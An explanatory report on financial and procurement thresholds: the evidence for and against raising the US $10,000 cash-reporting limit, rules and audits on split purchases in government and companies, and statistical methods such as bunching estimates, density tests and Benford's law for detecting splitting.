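The IRS's criminal investigators make the opposite case with figures from their own work. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) reports that they opened 1,710 investigations in fiscal year 2025. In 66.8 percent of them, at least one CTR named the main person under investigation. Of those investigations, 89.1 percent had at least one aggregated CTR, which a bank files after adding up several transactions in a day. So about 60 percent of all the investigations involved a person whose smaller transactions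 had crossed $10,000 only as a daily total.

The CTRs that investigators used were typically for small amounts, with a median of $12,000 for cash paid in and $12,543 for cash taken out. The IRS (2026) cited these figures to support the current threshold, and its chief investigator, Guy Ficco, argued that CTRs often serve as evidence in court.

These figures have no comparison group. The IRS investigates many people who handle a lot of cash, and a restaurant owner with no criminal record may well have CTRs too. The low medians may also have little to do with crime, because small cash transactions are more common than large ones and the median of all CTRs could also be not far above $10,000. Although 46 percent of the investigations involved a primary subject with a CTR below $20,000, some of these people may also have had larger CTRs that a higher threshold would still have captured.

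Investigations also seldom begin with a CTR. About 200 of the 1,710 investigations began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and 9.2 percent of those, or about 18, began with a CTR. Nearly all the rest of the 200 began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). CTRs seem to be more useful once investigators have a suspect and want to trace the person's cash.

Neither GAO's nor the IRS's data can measure how much crime the reporting rule prevents. GAO counted how often agencies opened reports, and the IRS counted how often reports named people it was already investigating. If a drug dealer keeps cash out of banks for fear of a CTR, the rule has made the dealer's business harder, but no bank files a report. Investigators may also open reports in cases that would have succeeded without them. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare crime in similar places with different thresholds,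 and even then some of the crime might only have moved from one place to another.

### Whether to raise the threshold to $30,000

Representative Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, has proposed the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act. In a statement from his office, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), he argues that Congress meant to monitor significant and unusual transactions, and that inflation has brought ordinary ones under the rule. His *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1799* (2026) would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, less than half of GAO's $72,880, within 180 days of becoming law and adjust it for inflation every five years.

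A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would also raise the threshold to $30,000, according to an article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The bill's sponsors are John Kennedy and Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee. According to the trade publication AML Intelligence, Scott says the change would let law enforcement focus on real criminals and spare financial institutions burdensome paperwork.

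The IRS's medians are the best evidence against raising the threshold. If half of the CTRs its investigators use are for roughly $12,000 or less, a threshold of $30,000 would eliminate more than half of them. Investigators could still use suspicious activity reports (SARs), which named the primary subject in nearly 80 percent of investigations. But a SAR depends on somebody at the bank noticing something wrong, and Loudermilk's bill would also raise the usual minimum for a SAR from $5,000 to $10,000.

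A higher threshold would make large sums easier to split. Someone with $90,000 in cash now needs nine deposits of $10,000 on different days to avoid a report, but would need only three if the threshold were $30,000. Someone with $28,000 would not have to split it at all. Fewer honest businesses would also be tempted to structure. A shop that takes in $12,000 over a weekend could deposit it all without a form, so its owner would no longer risk committing a crime by holding some back to avoid one.

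The case for raising the threshold somewhat is reasonably strong, because investigators don't open most of the reports and inflation has lowered its real value. How far to raise it is much less clear. Nobody has published how many investigations would have failed without CTRs for amounts between $10,000 and $30,000, a figure that would settle most of the argument.

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required Treasury to review the thresholds and report to Congress by January 2022. Four years after that deadline, Loudermilk's amendment included an instruction to Treasury to carry out the review and submit the report.

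The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), an association of community banks that supports it. The committee sent it to the full House on 19 March, and it joined the calendar of bills awaiting debate (*H.R. 1799*, reported text, 2026).

Treasury can change the $10,000 threshold for banks without Congress, because it set that figure by regulation. Congress set the equivalent figure for car dealers and other ordinary businesses by statute. In July 2026, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Gacki replied that Treasury's top officials were discussing it, although a related proposal for new rules had left it out.

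PYMNTS reported that Bessent's idea of setting higher thresholds for customers a bank has known longer is partly meant to reduce community banks' work. It would eliminate many reports about familiar local shops while keeping the lower threshold for new customers. It would also make an old account more valuable to a launderer, who might try to buy or borrow the business that owns it.

### Lower thresholds near the Mexican border

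While Treasury considers a higher national threshold, FinCEN has used geographic targeting orders to lower the threshold for some businesses near the border with Mexico. These orders can also add record-keeping duties, as FinCEN explains in *SWB GTO FAQs* (2026). A 2025 order required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes to report cash transactions of $200 or more within 15 days, according to MY-CPE, a training company for accountants. FinCEN later raised the threshold to $1,000, the amount in the Texas and New Mexico order that Blankenship describes.

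Splitting takes more work when the reporting threshold is lower. A customer with $9,000 in cash would normally trigger no CTR, but if a business must report transactions of $1,000 or more, the customer needs ten transactions to avoid a report. If the threshold is $200, the customer needs 46. If each transaction has an independent 2 percent chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent with ten transactions and about 60 percent with 46.

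These numbers hold only if the customer keeps using businesses covered by the order. A professional launderer can drive to another ZIP code or use a bank, where the threshold is still $10,000. Someone without a car or bank account who cashes pay cheques at the corner shop has less choice, and may have to provide identity documents to send $250 to a relative.

The businesses also have to do the paperwork. Suppose a shop handles 60 cash transactions of $200 or more in a day, six of them for at least $1,000, and each report takes ten minutes. Reporting would take ten hours of staff time a day with a $200 threshold and one hour with a $1,000 threshold. The shop would have to absorb the cost of that time or pass it on to customers, while a competitor just outside the area would have no extra reports to file.

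## Split purchases and invoices inside organisations

Companies and government agencies let junior staff approve small purchases but require someone more senior to approve large ones. Rules against splitting usually require staff to compare the threshold with the total cost of everything they know they need, however that cost is divided among orders and invoices.

### From request to payment

Several people normally handle a purchase. An employee requests the goods, someone with enough authority approves the request, a buyer places the order, a storekeeper records the delivery and the supplier sends an invoice. Before paying, accounts staff compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

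In the US government, the value of a purchase also determines how much competition it needs. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewritten version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, covers commercial goods and services. Officials can buy these without competing quotations up to the micro-purchase threshold of $15,000. Between $15,000 and $350,000, an official who approaches suppliers directly must ask at least three for a quotation. Above $350,000, the official normally has to advertise the request, and above $9 million, the official must ask for full proposals or formal bids. Splitting a purchase to stay below any of these thresholds can therefore save the official work.

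Suppose the company with the $10,000 approval rule needs $24,000 of shelving for a new warehouse. An employee who wants to avoid the manager's approval can place three orders of $8,000, one for each aisle. Whoever approves the second order will not notice the split unless they look up the first.

Purchase cards, the payment cards an organisation issues to its staff, make it easier to split purchases. The cardholder often chooses, orders and pays in one step, and the bank refuses only payments above the card's limit. If three colleagues each put $8,000 of shelving on their own cards, a reviewer reading one cardholder's statement sees only a third of the purchase.

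Splitting the invoices is harder when there is a written order, because all three invoices refer to it and accounts staff can add them up. But some organisations skip the written order for small purchases. According to Louisiana State University's *Split Purchasing* (2021), a supplier may fill a verbal order of $5,000 or less, and the invoice then goes straight to the accounts department. The invoice may be the first document that accounts staff see, so three invoices look like three purchases. The university tells staff to report any supplier who offers to spread materials over several invoices. A department that splits invoices may have to pay them from outside funds and may lose its authority to buy.

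A purchase can also be split over time. If the company rents the shelving for $2,000 a month, no single bill comes near $10,000, although everyone knew when they signed that it would cost $24,000 a year. Or an employee can sign a contract for $9,000 and add $8,000 and then $7,000 in later amendments. Software that compares each amendment with the limit approves both. If it compares the new contract total instead, it sends the first amendment to the manager, because that amendment brings the total to $17,000.

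### The requirement known at the time

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 13* (2026) prohibits federal buyers from breaking a requirement above the micro-purchase threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules for larger ones. The threshold is $15,000 for most purchases but lower for construction and many services. For contingency operations, such as some military deployments, it is $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 abroad, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*.

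The wording of the ban is changing. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have already adopted the rewritten regulation as a temporary departure from the published text. The government proposed a permanent version on 18 September 2026. Part 12 of the rewritten text, the *FAR Overhaul*, forbids dividing a requirement merely to use a particular procedure. Part 13, on noncommercial purchases, keeps the ban for requirements above $350,000. Unlike the older text, neither ban mentions micro-purchases by name, but DAU, the Defense Department's training university for buyers, still tells officials not to split them.

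The Army's supplement to the regulation explains what a requirement is. Under its section *Split Purchases*, the requirement is everything the buyer knows to be needed when making the purchase, in quantity and price. A buyer who deliberately divides that requirement to stay within a limit has made a split purchase. The section then gives examples, including these:

| Purchases | Split? | Reason |
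|---|---|---|
| Two $100 purchases from one supplier on one day | No | The $200 total is below the threshold |
| $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Wednesday, as two requests arrive | No | The buyer did not know about the second request on Monday |
| Similar items from several suppliers on one day, with a total above the limit | Yes | The buyer knew the total at the first purchase |
| The same items bought by several cardholders under one supervisor, with a total above the limit | Yes | The total was known |
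| A monthly service with each payment below the threshold and the year's total above it | Yes | The yearly total was known |

The two $100 purchases would be allowed even if the buyer had planned both from the start, because a $200 purchase needs no further review. Whether the Monday and Wednesday purchases are a split depends on what the buyer knew. Their $11,000 total exceeded the $10,000 threshold in force until October 2025 but is below today's $15,000, so the example now needs larger amounts, such as $9,000 on Monday and $8,000 on Wednesday, which total $17,000. These purchases are a split if the customer had mentioned the second request on Monday, but not if it came as a surprise. The orders and invoices would be identical in both cases, so an auditor has to find out when the requests arrived.

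For a recurring service, the buyer usually knows the total in advance. A subscription at $1,400 a month costs $16,800 a year, so a buyer who expects to keep it for the year has a requirement above $15,000 from the first day, even though each payment is only $1,400.

The known-requirement test is fair to cardholders who could not have foreseen a second request, but it puts those who combine their orders at a disadvantage. If a cardholder buys once a day, the requirement is everything that came in that day. Suppose three requests for $6,000 each arrive in one day. A cardholder who orders each one immediately has three requirements of $6,000 and can pay for them all by card. If the cardholder instead waits until four o'clock to place one order, perhaps to get a discount, the requirement is $18,000 and must go to the contracting office.

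The test also depends on whose knowledge counts. An office manager who plans to replace 30 desks at $600 each could ask a cardholder for ten desks a month. The manager knows the total need is $18,000, but the cardholder learns of only $6,000 at a time. The Army's example of several cardholders under one supervisor applies when the total "is known", but it is unclear who must know it. An employer can prevent such splitting by requiring everyone who requests goods to state how much more of the same they expect to need that year.

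The word "merely" leaves some doubt about split purchases that also have a legitimate reason. For example, a buyer might order 15 desks from each of two shops because neither has 30 in stock. The federal wording may allow this, but it closely resembles the Army's example of buying similar items from several suppliers on one day. The Army tells cardholders to ask a legal adviser if they are unsure. They can also send the purchase to the contracting office, which can still use both shops.

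### How the European Union values a contract

Under European Union law, the whole need also counts, but what a particular buyer knew matters less. Article 5 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive requires a public authority to estimate the total amount payable, excluding VAT but including any options and renewals set out in the procurement documents. A one-year contract for €60,000 that the authority can renew three times at the same price therefore counts as €240,000 from the start.

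An authority that regularly buys the same type of goods or services must add up a year's contracts for them. It can use the actual total for the previous 12 months, adjusted for expected changes, or estimate the total for the next 12. An office that spends €3,000 a week on printing supplies has to treat this as a purchase of about €156,000. Under the Army's test, each week's order could be a separate requirement if the buyer really learned of the needs one at a time.

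If a service contract has no fixed term and no total price, the authority multiplies the monthly cost by 48. A cleaning contract at €4,000 a month then counts as €192,000. Under the yearly total used in the Army's example, it would count as €48,000.

The directive forbids an authority from choosing a valuation method with the intention of escaping the rules. Its ban on subdivision is stricter, because it applies to any division that has the effect of escaping them, "unless justified by objective reasons". The US ban depends on the buyer's purpose, as the offence of structuring does. An auditor in Europe, by contrast, can start from the amounts, and the authority then needs an objective reason for dividing the purchase.

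The total normally includes the needs of all the authority's departments, but a department that is independently responsible for its own purchasing may value its needs separately. The estimate must be valid when the authority invites bids or, if it publishes no invitation, when it starts the procedure. An honest estimate therefore does not become a violation if the need grows later.

Authorities may still divide a large contract into lots, which can help small firms to bid, but the total value of the lots decides whether the directive applies. They may award some small lots outside the directive's procedures if each is below €80,000 for goods or services (or €1 million for construction) and together they make up no more than 20 percent of the value of all the lots. In a €1 million purchase of supplies, for example, an authority could award two lots of €75,000 this way, but a third lot of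 that size would bring the exempted amount to €225,000, above the €200,000 allowed. The cap prevents an authority from using this exception to split the whole contract.

### Audits of government purchase cards

An employee of the US Federal Aviation Administration arranged for a vendor to bill a $24,591 purchase over several months to stay within the limit on the employee's purchase card. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported the case on 28 September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026). If the employee's limit was $10,000, the micro-purchase threshold at the time, three bills would have been enough, and each would have looked ordinary to a reviewer who saw it alone.

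The auditors tested 107 of the department's 382,188 card transactions from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and 45 failed at least one required control. From these results, they estimated that about $123 million of the $362.3 million spent had failed a control. The department wanted to count only ten sampled purchases that broke the competition rules, worth $280,775. That figure covers only the sample, so it cannot serve as an estimate for the whole programme. Neither figure measures how much money the department lost or how much of the spending its staff split.

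Some cardholders skipped competitive bidding without splitting their purchases. One rented flight-training simulators for $10,920 and $39,880 without asking several vendors for bids. An audit that samples single transactions will probably miss many splits, because an auditor can find missing bids in the file for one purchase but can see a split only by comparing several bills. The count of ten such failures of competition and one reported split is therefore weak evidence that staff ignore the rules far more often than they evade them.

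The department has had this problem for a long time. An earlier audit, *DOT Use of Government Credit Cards* (2001), reviewed 785 transactions worth about $1.2 million. It found that the purchases were generally reasonable but the controls for identifying split purchases were weak.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then another 16 from the same vendor 22 minutes later. Another cardholder split an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately. The cardholder who bought the cables should have been able to show a second request if a ward had asked for more during those 22 minutes.

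South Africa's Special Investigating Unit, which investigates corruption in public bodies, has found a similar problem with larger contracts. The unit told Mabena (2026) that splitting tenders to avoid open competition is common in the country (*Widespread 'tender splitting' in government procurement flagged by SIU*).

### Why honest staff split, and where to set the threshold

A hospital can use 32 bed cables, and nothing in the account of that purchase suggests theft. Honest employees often split purchases to save time. Suppose a leaking pipe causes $800 of damage a day, the repair costs $12,000, and the manager takes three weeks to approve anything above $10,000. Waiting for approval would cost the company $16,800 in damage, more than the repair, so an employee who breaks the rule by asking the plumber for two $6,000 invoices saves the company money.

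Urgent needs make split purchases more likely. According to another issue of FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the Interior Department's inspector general identified nearly 30,000 card transactions related to COVID-19, worth more than $19.7 million, in the year from March 2020. The inspector general warned that transactions in such situations carry a high risk of fraud and waste, including split purchases. The transactions averaged only about $660, however, so most were probably too small to need splitting.

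Raising the threshold removes the reason for some splits. The US Postal Service raised its purchase-card threshold from $10,000 to $25,000 in April 2024 to support work on its buildings, according to USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*. The federal micro-purchase threshold began at $2,500 in the 1990s, then rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. It is now $15,000, six times its original level, while prices have slightly more than doubled. A cardholder could now buy all 32 cables in one $5,800 purchase, but the aviation employee's $24,591 purchase would still exceed the threshold.

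The disadvantage of a higher threshold is that nobody reviews the purchases between the old threshold and the new one, and a dishonest employee needs fewer pieces to split a large sum. GSA SmartPay tells agencies that they can set cardholders' limits below the legal maximum and should consider what they buy and which spending controls they already have. A maintenance supervisor may need a $15,000 limit, while $1,000 may be enough for somebody who buys stationery.

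Wherever an organisation sets the threshold, some purchases will cost slightly more. If approval above $10,000 takes three weeks, staff will be tempted to split a $10,500 purchase, and raising the threshold to $15,000 only moves the temptation to purchases of $15,500. Faster approval reduces the temptation wherever the threshold is set. The company could let a deputy approve purchases between $10,000 and $25,000 on the same day, and keep the slower review for larger ones. If the plumber's $12,000 repair waited one day instead of three weeks, the delay would cost $800 and the employee would have little reason to ask for two invoices.

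Organisations can also have a separate procedure for emergencies. The rewritten federal regulation lets agencies set higher thresholds for some on-the-spot purchases in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". Staff can then buy what they need openly, without splitting the purchase. But they may also call ordinary purchases urgent, so a manager should check afterwards that the emergency was real.

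A standing contract works better for recurring needs than a higher card limit. Louisiana State University requires departments to tell its purchasing office about items they buy repeatedly, so the office can stock them or arrange a contract. Federal agencies can use a blanket purchase agreement, a kind of charge account with a supplier. It names the people who may order, sets a limit for each purchase, and can also cap the total. Someone with authority considers the expected spending once, at the start, and staff can then order small quantities as needed without hiding the total amount.

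## Statistical signs of splitting

If staff often trim or divide payments to stay below a $10,000 threshold, a chart of all the company's payments by amount will show bunching, an excess of payments just under the threshold. An auditor can measure bunching without opening any invoices, but cannot tell from it which payments belong to a split or why anyone made them.

### Measuring the excess

The auditor sorts payments by amount into bins of equal width and counts the payments in each. Small payments are usually more common than large ones, so the counts fall gradually as the amounts rise. The auditor then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold, and uses it to estimate how many payments those bins would hold if there were no threshold. The excess is the actual number of payments in the bins just below the threshold minus the number estimated from the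 curve.

The counts in this table are invented and cover a year of payments at the company with the $10,000 approval rule. The curve is a straight line fitted to the five bins outside the $9,001 to $11,000 range.

| Payment | Count | Curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,501–$8,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $8,001–$8,500 | 113 | 114 | −1 |
| $8,501–$9,000 | 109 | 108 | +1 |
| $9,001–$9,500 (left out) | 130 | 102 | +28 |
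| $9,501–$10,000 (left out) | 198 | 96 | +102 |
| $10,001–$10,500 (left out) | 41 | 90 | −49 |
| $10,501–$11,000 (left out) | 62 | 84 | −22 |
| $11,001–$11,500 | 79 | 78 | +1 |
| $11,501–$12,000 | 71 | 72 | −1 |

If *Cⱼ* is the count in bin *j* and *Ĉⱼ* is the height of the curve there, the excess *B* is the sum of the differences over the left-out bins below the threshold:

*B* = Σ (*Cⱼ* − *Ĉⱼ*)

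Here *B* is 28 + 102, or 130 payments. Researchers often divide *B* by the curve's average height in those bins, which is 99 here. The result, *b*, is about 1.3.

The table also shows 71 payments missing just above the threshold. Some of these may be orders for $10,400 that staff trimmed to $9,900. Trimmed orders from this range can explain at most 71 of the 130 extra payments, which leaves at least 59 unexplained. A dozen purchases of $48,000, each split into five payments of $9,600, would be enough to account for those 59.

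Looking for bunching can also miss splits. If an employee divides a $10,400 purchase in half, the chart shows two payments of $5,200, far from the threshold.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, used this method on public contracts in the Czech Republic. From July 2006, officials could choose which companies to invite to bid if they estimated the contract's value below a threshold and invited at least five companies. For construction, the threshold was CZK 20 million, or about $1 million.

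In a 2015 draft of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold sorted construction contracts into bins of CZK 250,000, left out the three bins below the threshold and fitted a curve that could change direction six times. They found 581 extra contracts, which made *b* about 9.4. The curve therefore averaged about 62 contracts per bin, and the three bins held roughly 770 contracts instead of the expected 190.

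The value of *b* depends heavily on the width of the bins. In Palguta and Pertold's online appendix, it drops from 11.6 with bins of CZK 200,000 to 5.5 with bins of CZK 500,000. Most of this drop occurs because a wider bin holds more contracts, so the same excess is a smaller multiple of that number. The number of extra contracts changes much less, from 574 to 677. Values of *b* from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the bins are equally wide.

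### Testing for a jump

The density test, which the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008, checks only whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. The analyst estimates how densely transactions are packed on each side, using amounts close to the threshold, and compares the two densities where they meet:

*θ* = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

Here *f*₊ is the density just above the threshold and *f*₋ is the density just below it. If there is no jump, *θ* is zero. For the invented payments, the two bins next to $10,000 give a rough value of ln(41/198), or −1.6, so payments just above the threshold are about a fifth as common as those just below. For the Czech contracts, Palguta and Pertold estimated *θ* at −3.29 for construction, −0.80 for services and −0.46 for goods. The density just above the threshold was therefore about 4 percent of the density just below it for construction, 45 percent for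 services and 63 percent for goods.

To measure bunching, the analyst must assume a shape for the curve across the whole left-out range. The density test needs only the weaker assumption that the distribution would not otherwise jump at the threshold. But it doesn't estimate the number of extra transactions, and it can miss people who stay well below the threshold, for example by splitting a purchase into payments of $8,500. It can also find a jump when nobody has split or trimmed a payment. For example, the density would drop at $10,000 if the company cancelled every purchase slightly above that amount.

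Round numbers can distort the results of both methods, because people tend to agree on amounts such as $10,000 even where there is no threshold. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found spikes at multiples of $5,000 in US federal contracts. A spike remained at $100,000 after the government raised the threshold for simplified purchasing from that amount to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011.

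A comparison with contracts that faced no threshold helps rule this out. In 2005, before the Czech reform, the same curve-fitting method gave a *b* of 2.9 for construction at CZK 20 million, small enough to be due to chance. In 2007 it was 12.1. Palguta and Pertold also compared against the earlier distribution instead of a fitted curve, and found that the number of construction contracts in the last bin below the threshold had risen 156 percent. The spike stayed at CZK 20 million until 2010 while construction prices rose. If the government had simply needed many projects of that size, the spike would have moved up with prices.

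In Colombia, each public body's thresholds depend on its annual budget, so similar buyers can face different thresholds in the same year. In 2019, a body with a budget slightly below $30.84 million had a threshold of $7,112, while one with a slightly larger budget had a threshold of $11,430. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used the buyers with the higher threshold to estimate what the others would have done without a threshold at $7,112.

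In 2011, Hungary began allowing buyers to invite bidders of their choice for contracts with an estimated value below HUF 25 million. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) compares contracts from before and after the change. The table shows the Hungarian result alongside the other three.

| Study | Contracts | Threshold | Excess just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palguta and Pertold | Czech Republic, 2005–2010, over 45,000 | CZK 20 million for construction, lower for goods and services | 581 contracts for construction, 501 for services, 282 for goods |
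| Szucs | Hungary, 2009–2014, about 51,000, excluding construction | HUF 25 million (about $90,000) | A large spike that was absent before the reform |
| Carril | US federal agencies, 2006–2016 | $100,000, then $150,000 | At $100,000, almost ten times the average count in a $1,000 bin |
| Ivars and Olave Cruz | Colombia, 2018–2024, about 120,000 | Two thresholds that depend on the buyer's budget | 60 percent of the comparison buyers' contracts in the same range at the lower threshold, 27 percent at the higher |

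Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied the 2012 and 2016 changes to the Czech thresholds and also found contracts concentrated near them.

### Splitting or shrinking

A buyer can get below a threshold by splitting a purchase or by buying less. Where the threshold applies to an estimate, as in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Colombia, the buyer can also lower the estimate without changing the purchase. In Colombia, 13 percent of contracts awarded through the simplest type of auction cost more than the estimate. All three methods can produce the same spike just below the threshold, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

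Linked orders are the most direct evidence of splitting. Carril tested for them in US contracts by keeping only cases in which an office awarded a company a single contract in the fiscal year. If offices had been splitting purchases into several contracts with one company, the spike should have shrunk, but it hardly changed. It also hardly changed when Carril kept only cases in which an office bought a product once in the year, which removes most splits between suppliers.

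Carril estimates that raising the US threshold added about 4,100 contracts and more than $500 million in spending a year. If splitting had been common, the number of contracts should have fallen. Before 2011, an office could avoid the full procedure for a $120,000 purchase by splitting it into contracts for $100,000 and $20,000; afterwards, it could do so with a single contract. Offices had apparently been trimming some purchases and giving up others to avoid the slower procedure.

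These results make it unlikely that splitting caused most of the US spike, but it could have caused some of it. An office that divided a purchase between two companies and recorded the halves under different product codes would pass both of Carril's filters. Carril also argues that splitting is unlikely to be widespread because the rules forbid it, but the ban is weak evidence given how often auditors find split purchases on government cards.

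In Hungary, Szucs added up each agency's contracts with each supplier over a year. If agencies had been splitting large contracts with one supplier, many of these totals would have been well above HUF 25 million, and the spike just below that value would have faded. It remained, so most agencies seem to have reduced the contract's value instead of splitting it.

Ivars and Olave Cruz searched for splits with a fixed rule. They linked contracts that one buyer had offered within seven days if the contracts were of the same type, differed by less than seven days in duration and had estimated values within 30 percent of each other. A rule like this would catch the hospital cardholder's two orders of bed cables but miss a $10,400 purchase split into $9,000 and $1,400.

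At Colombia's lower threshold, the excess of contracts below (60 percent) nearly matched the shortfall above (57 percent). This is consistent with buyers shrinking contracts to fit under the threshold, which moves each contract from one side to the other without changing the total number. At the higher threshold, the shortfall was 48 percent and the excess only 27 percent, so buyers may have abandoned some purchases.

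The evidence on splitting at the higher threshold is unclear, because the rule linked more contracts among the comparison buyers, who had no threshold there, than among the buyers who did. Ivars and Olave Cruz suspect that the comparison buyers were splitting contracts to stay below their own thresholds. The rule may also be picking up ordinary repeat orders. In September 2025, Ivars and Olave Cruz were still planning tests at made-up thresholds, which would help settle this.

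### Why buyers want to stay below the threshold

A spike reveals little about motive, because an official may want to save the organisation time, avoid personal effort or steer a contract to a friend. In Colombia, the spike at the lower threshold was almost twice as high in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, which suggests that many buyers were hurrying to spend their budgets before the year ended.

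Palguta and Pertold looked for favouritism by checking who won the contracts. Until 2014, Czech companies could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and leave no record of the owner. An official could secretly own part of such a company and award it a contract. After the 2006 reform, companies with anonymous owners became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the threshold. When they won, the final price relative to the estimate was also 8.9 percentage points higher than when a company with known owners won. For services the difference was 6.3 points, and for goods there was no clear effect.

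It is hard to see how anonymous owners could improve a building enough to justify the higher price, so this is fairly good evidence of favouritism in some contracts. But the threefold rise was only about three percentage points, so anonymous companies still won fewer than one in twenty of the construction contracts just below the threshold. Most of the Czech spike must have another cause, such as convenience or favours to companies whose owners were known.

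In Hungary, companies that won under the simpler procedure were about 32 percent less productive than those that won open auctions near the threshold. This was partly because agencies that tended to hire weak contractors also preferred the simpler procedure. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that the procedure itself lowered contractors' productivity by 12 percent and raised prices by 8 percent. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), also finds that the procedure benefited companies connected to the governing party.

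In the US, by contrast, cost overruns on contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 fell by about $2,800 on average, or 32 percent, when these contracts became eligible for simplified purchasing. Delays fell by almost six days, or 7 percent. The mix of contracts in this range also changed, because the higher threshold brought in purchases that offices would previously have trimmed or dropped. Carril found much the same improvement when comparing contracts from the same office for the same type of product, so the change in mix probably explains only part of it.

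Findings from Italy differ on the effects of giving buyers more discretion. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, found that letting buyers choose whom to invite made the same company more likely to win repeatedly, but did not worsen the results of public works and may have improved them. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, studied municipal works from 2009 to 2013. When a reform gave officials more choice, more contracts went to companies with a local politician among their managers or shareholders, and the winners were less productive.

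The quality of the buyer may explain much of the disagreement. Baltrunaite and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated among weaker agencies, and Carril estimates that officials who share the government's aims handle more than 82 percent of US contracts. Bunching also varies between buyers. A brief from the Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) found that in Italy it came largely from one big state-owned company, with much less among local administrations.

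Chile gave officials more freedom over small contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega found in *Discretionary Procurement* that contracts bunched just below the new threshold. They also found that purchasing became much faster and that prices for smaller contracts stayed stable, but unit prices rose in larger ones.

These differences lead to opposite advice about thresholds. In Szucs's simulations, the best Hungarian threshold was around HUF 6 million, far below the actual 25 million. In Carril's model, the best US threshold was $345,000, more than twice the $150,000 then in force. The US government has since raised the threshold to $350,000, although that buys less now than it did in the years Carril studied.

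### Tests for individual payments

Auditors can use bunching to decide where to look. About three-quarters of the Czech construction contracts in the three bins below the threshold were excess, compared with half for services and 40 percent for goods, so an auditor who can read only a few files would do best to start with construction. To find particular splits, however, the auditor needs tests that pick out individual payments or suppliers.

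One common test looks at leading digits. In many collections of amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of amounts that begin with the digits *d*:

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of amounts should begin with 1 and less than 5 percent with 9. The law also applies to the first two digits together. About 0.45 percent of amounts should begin with 96, which is 22 or 23 in a set of 5,000 payments.

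If somebody splits $48,000 into five payments of $9,600, that number rises to about 28, an increase that chance alone often produces. Ten such splits would bring it to about 72, which would stand out. The digit test is therefore better at detecting repeated splitting than a single split. It can also reveal unwritten limits. If a manager never questions invoices below $3,000, the auditor may find more invoices than expected beginning with 29.

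An excess can have innocent causes, such as a supplier that charges $960 every month. Benford's law also fits poorly when most amounts come from a price list or fall within a narrow range.

A more direct test is to search for several payments to the same supplier within a few days that are each below the threshold but together exceed it. The auditor can add conditions, such as the same requester or similar goods. A short interval keeps the list of matches manageable but misses invoices spaced further apart.

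Totals over a moving period catch slower splits. For each payment, the auditor adds up everything the supplier received over a period such as the previous 30 days, and flags those payments if the total is above $10,000. This works better than using calendar months. If a supplier receives $6,000 on 30 January and another $6,000 on 2 February, both monthly totals are below the threshold, but the 30-day total is $12,000. The auditor should leave out payments under a contract that a manager has approved at its full value, or the flagged payments will include many rent and electricity bills.

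Other ways around a threshold don't produce an unusual cluster of payments. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for corruption investigators, gives the example of officials who raise the limit for awarding contracts without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. An auditor who looked only for payments just below $50,000 would miss this, so auditors should also check who changed the limit and why.

### How many honest cases a test flags

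Even an accurate test flags mostly honest payments if splitting is rare. Suppose a large company has 20,000 groups of payments in a year, each to one supplier within 30 days, and 100 of these groups are splits. A test flags 90 percent of the splits and only 4 percent of the honest groups. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Splits | Honest groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 796 | 886 |
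| Not flagged | 10 | 19,104 | 19,114 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The test flags almost nine honest groups for each real split. In general, if a share *π* of the groups are splits, and the test flags a share *s* of the splits and a share *f* of the honest groups, the number of honest groups flagged for each split is:

*f* × (1 − *π*) / (*s* × *π*)

If only 10 of the 20,000 groups were splits, the same test would flag about 89 honest groups for each real one.

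The auditor can shorten the list by adding a second condition, such as that the orders came from the same employee within seven days. Suppose 70 percent of the flagged splits meet this condition but only 10 percent of the flagged honest groups do. The list shrinks to 63 splits and about 80 honest groups. If each group takes 20 minutes to check, the work falls from 295 hours to about 48, but the auditor now misses 37 of the 100 splits instead of 10.

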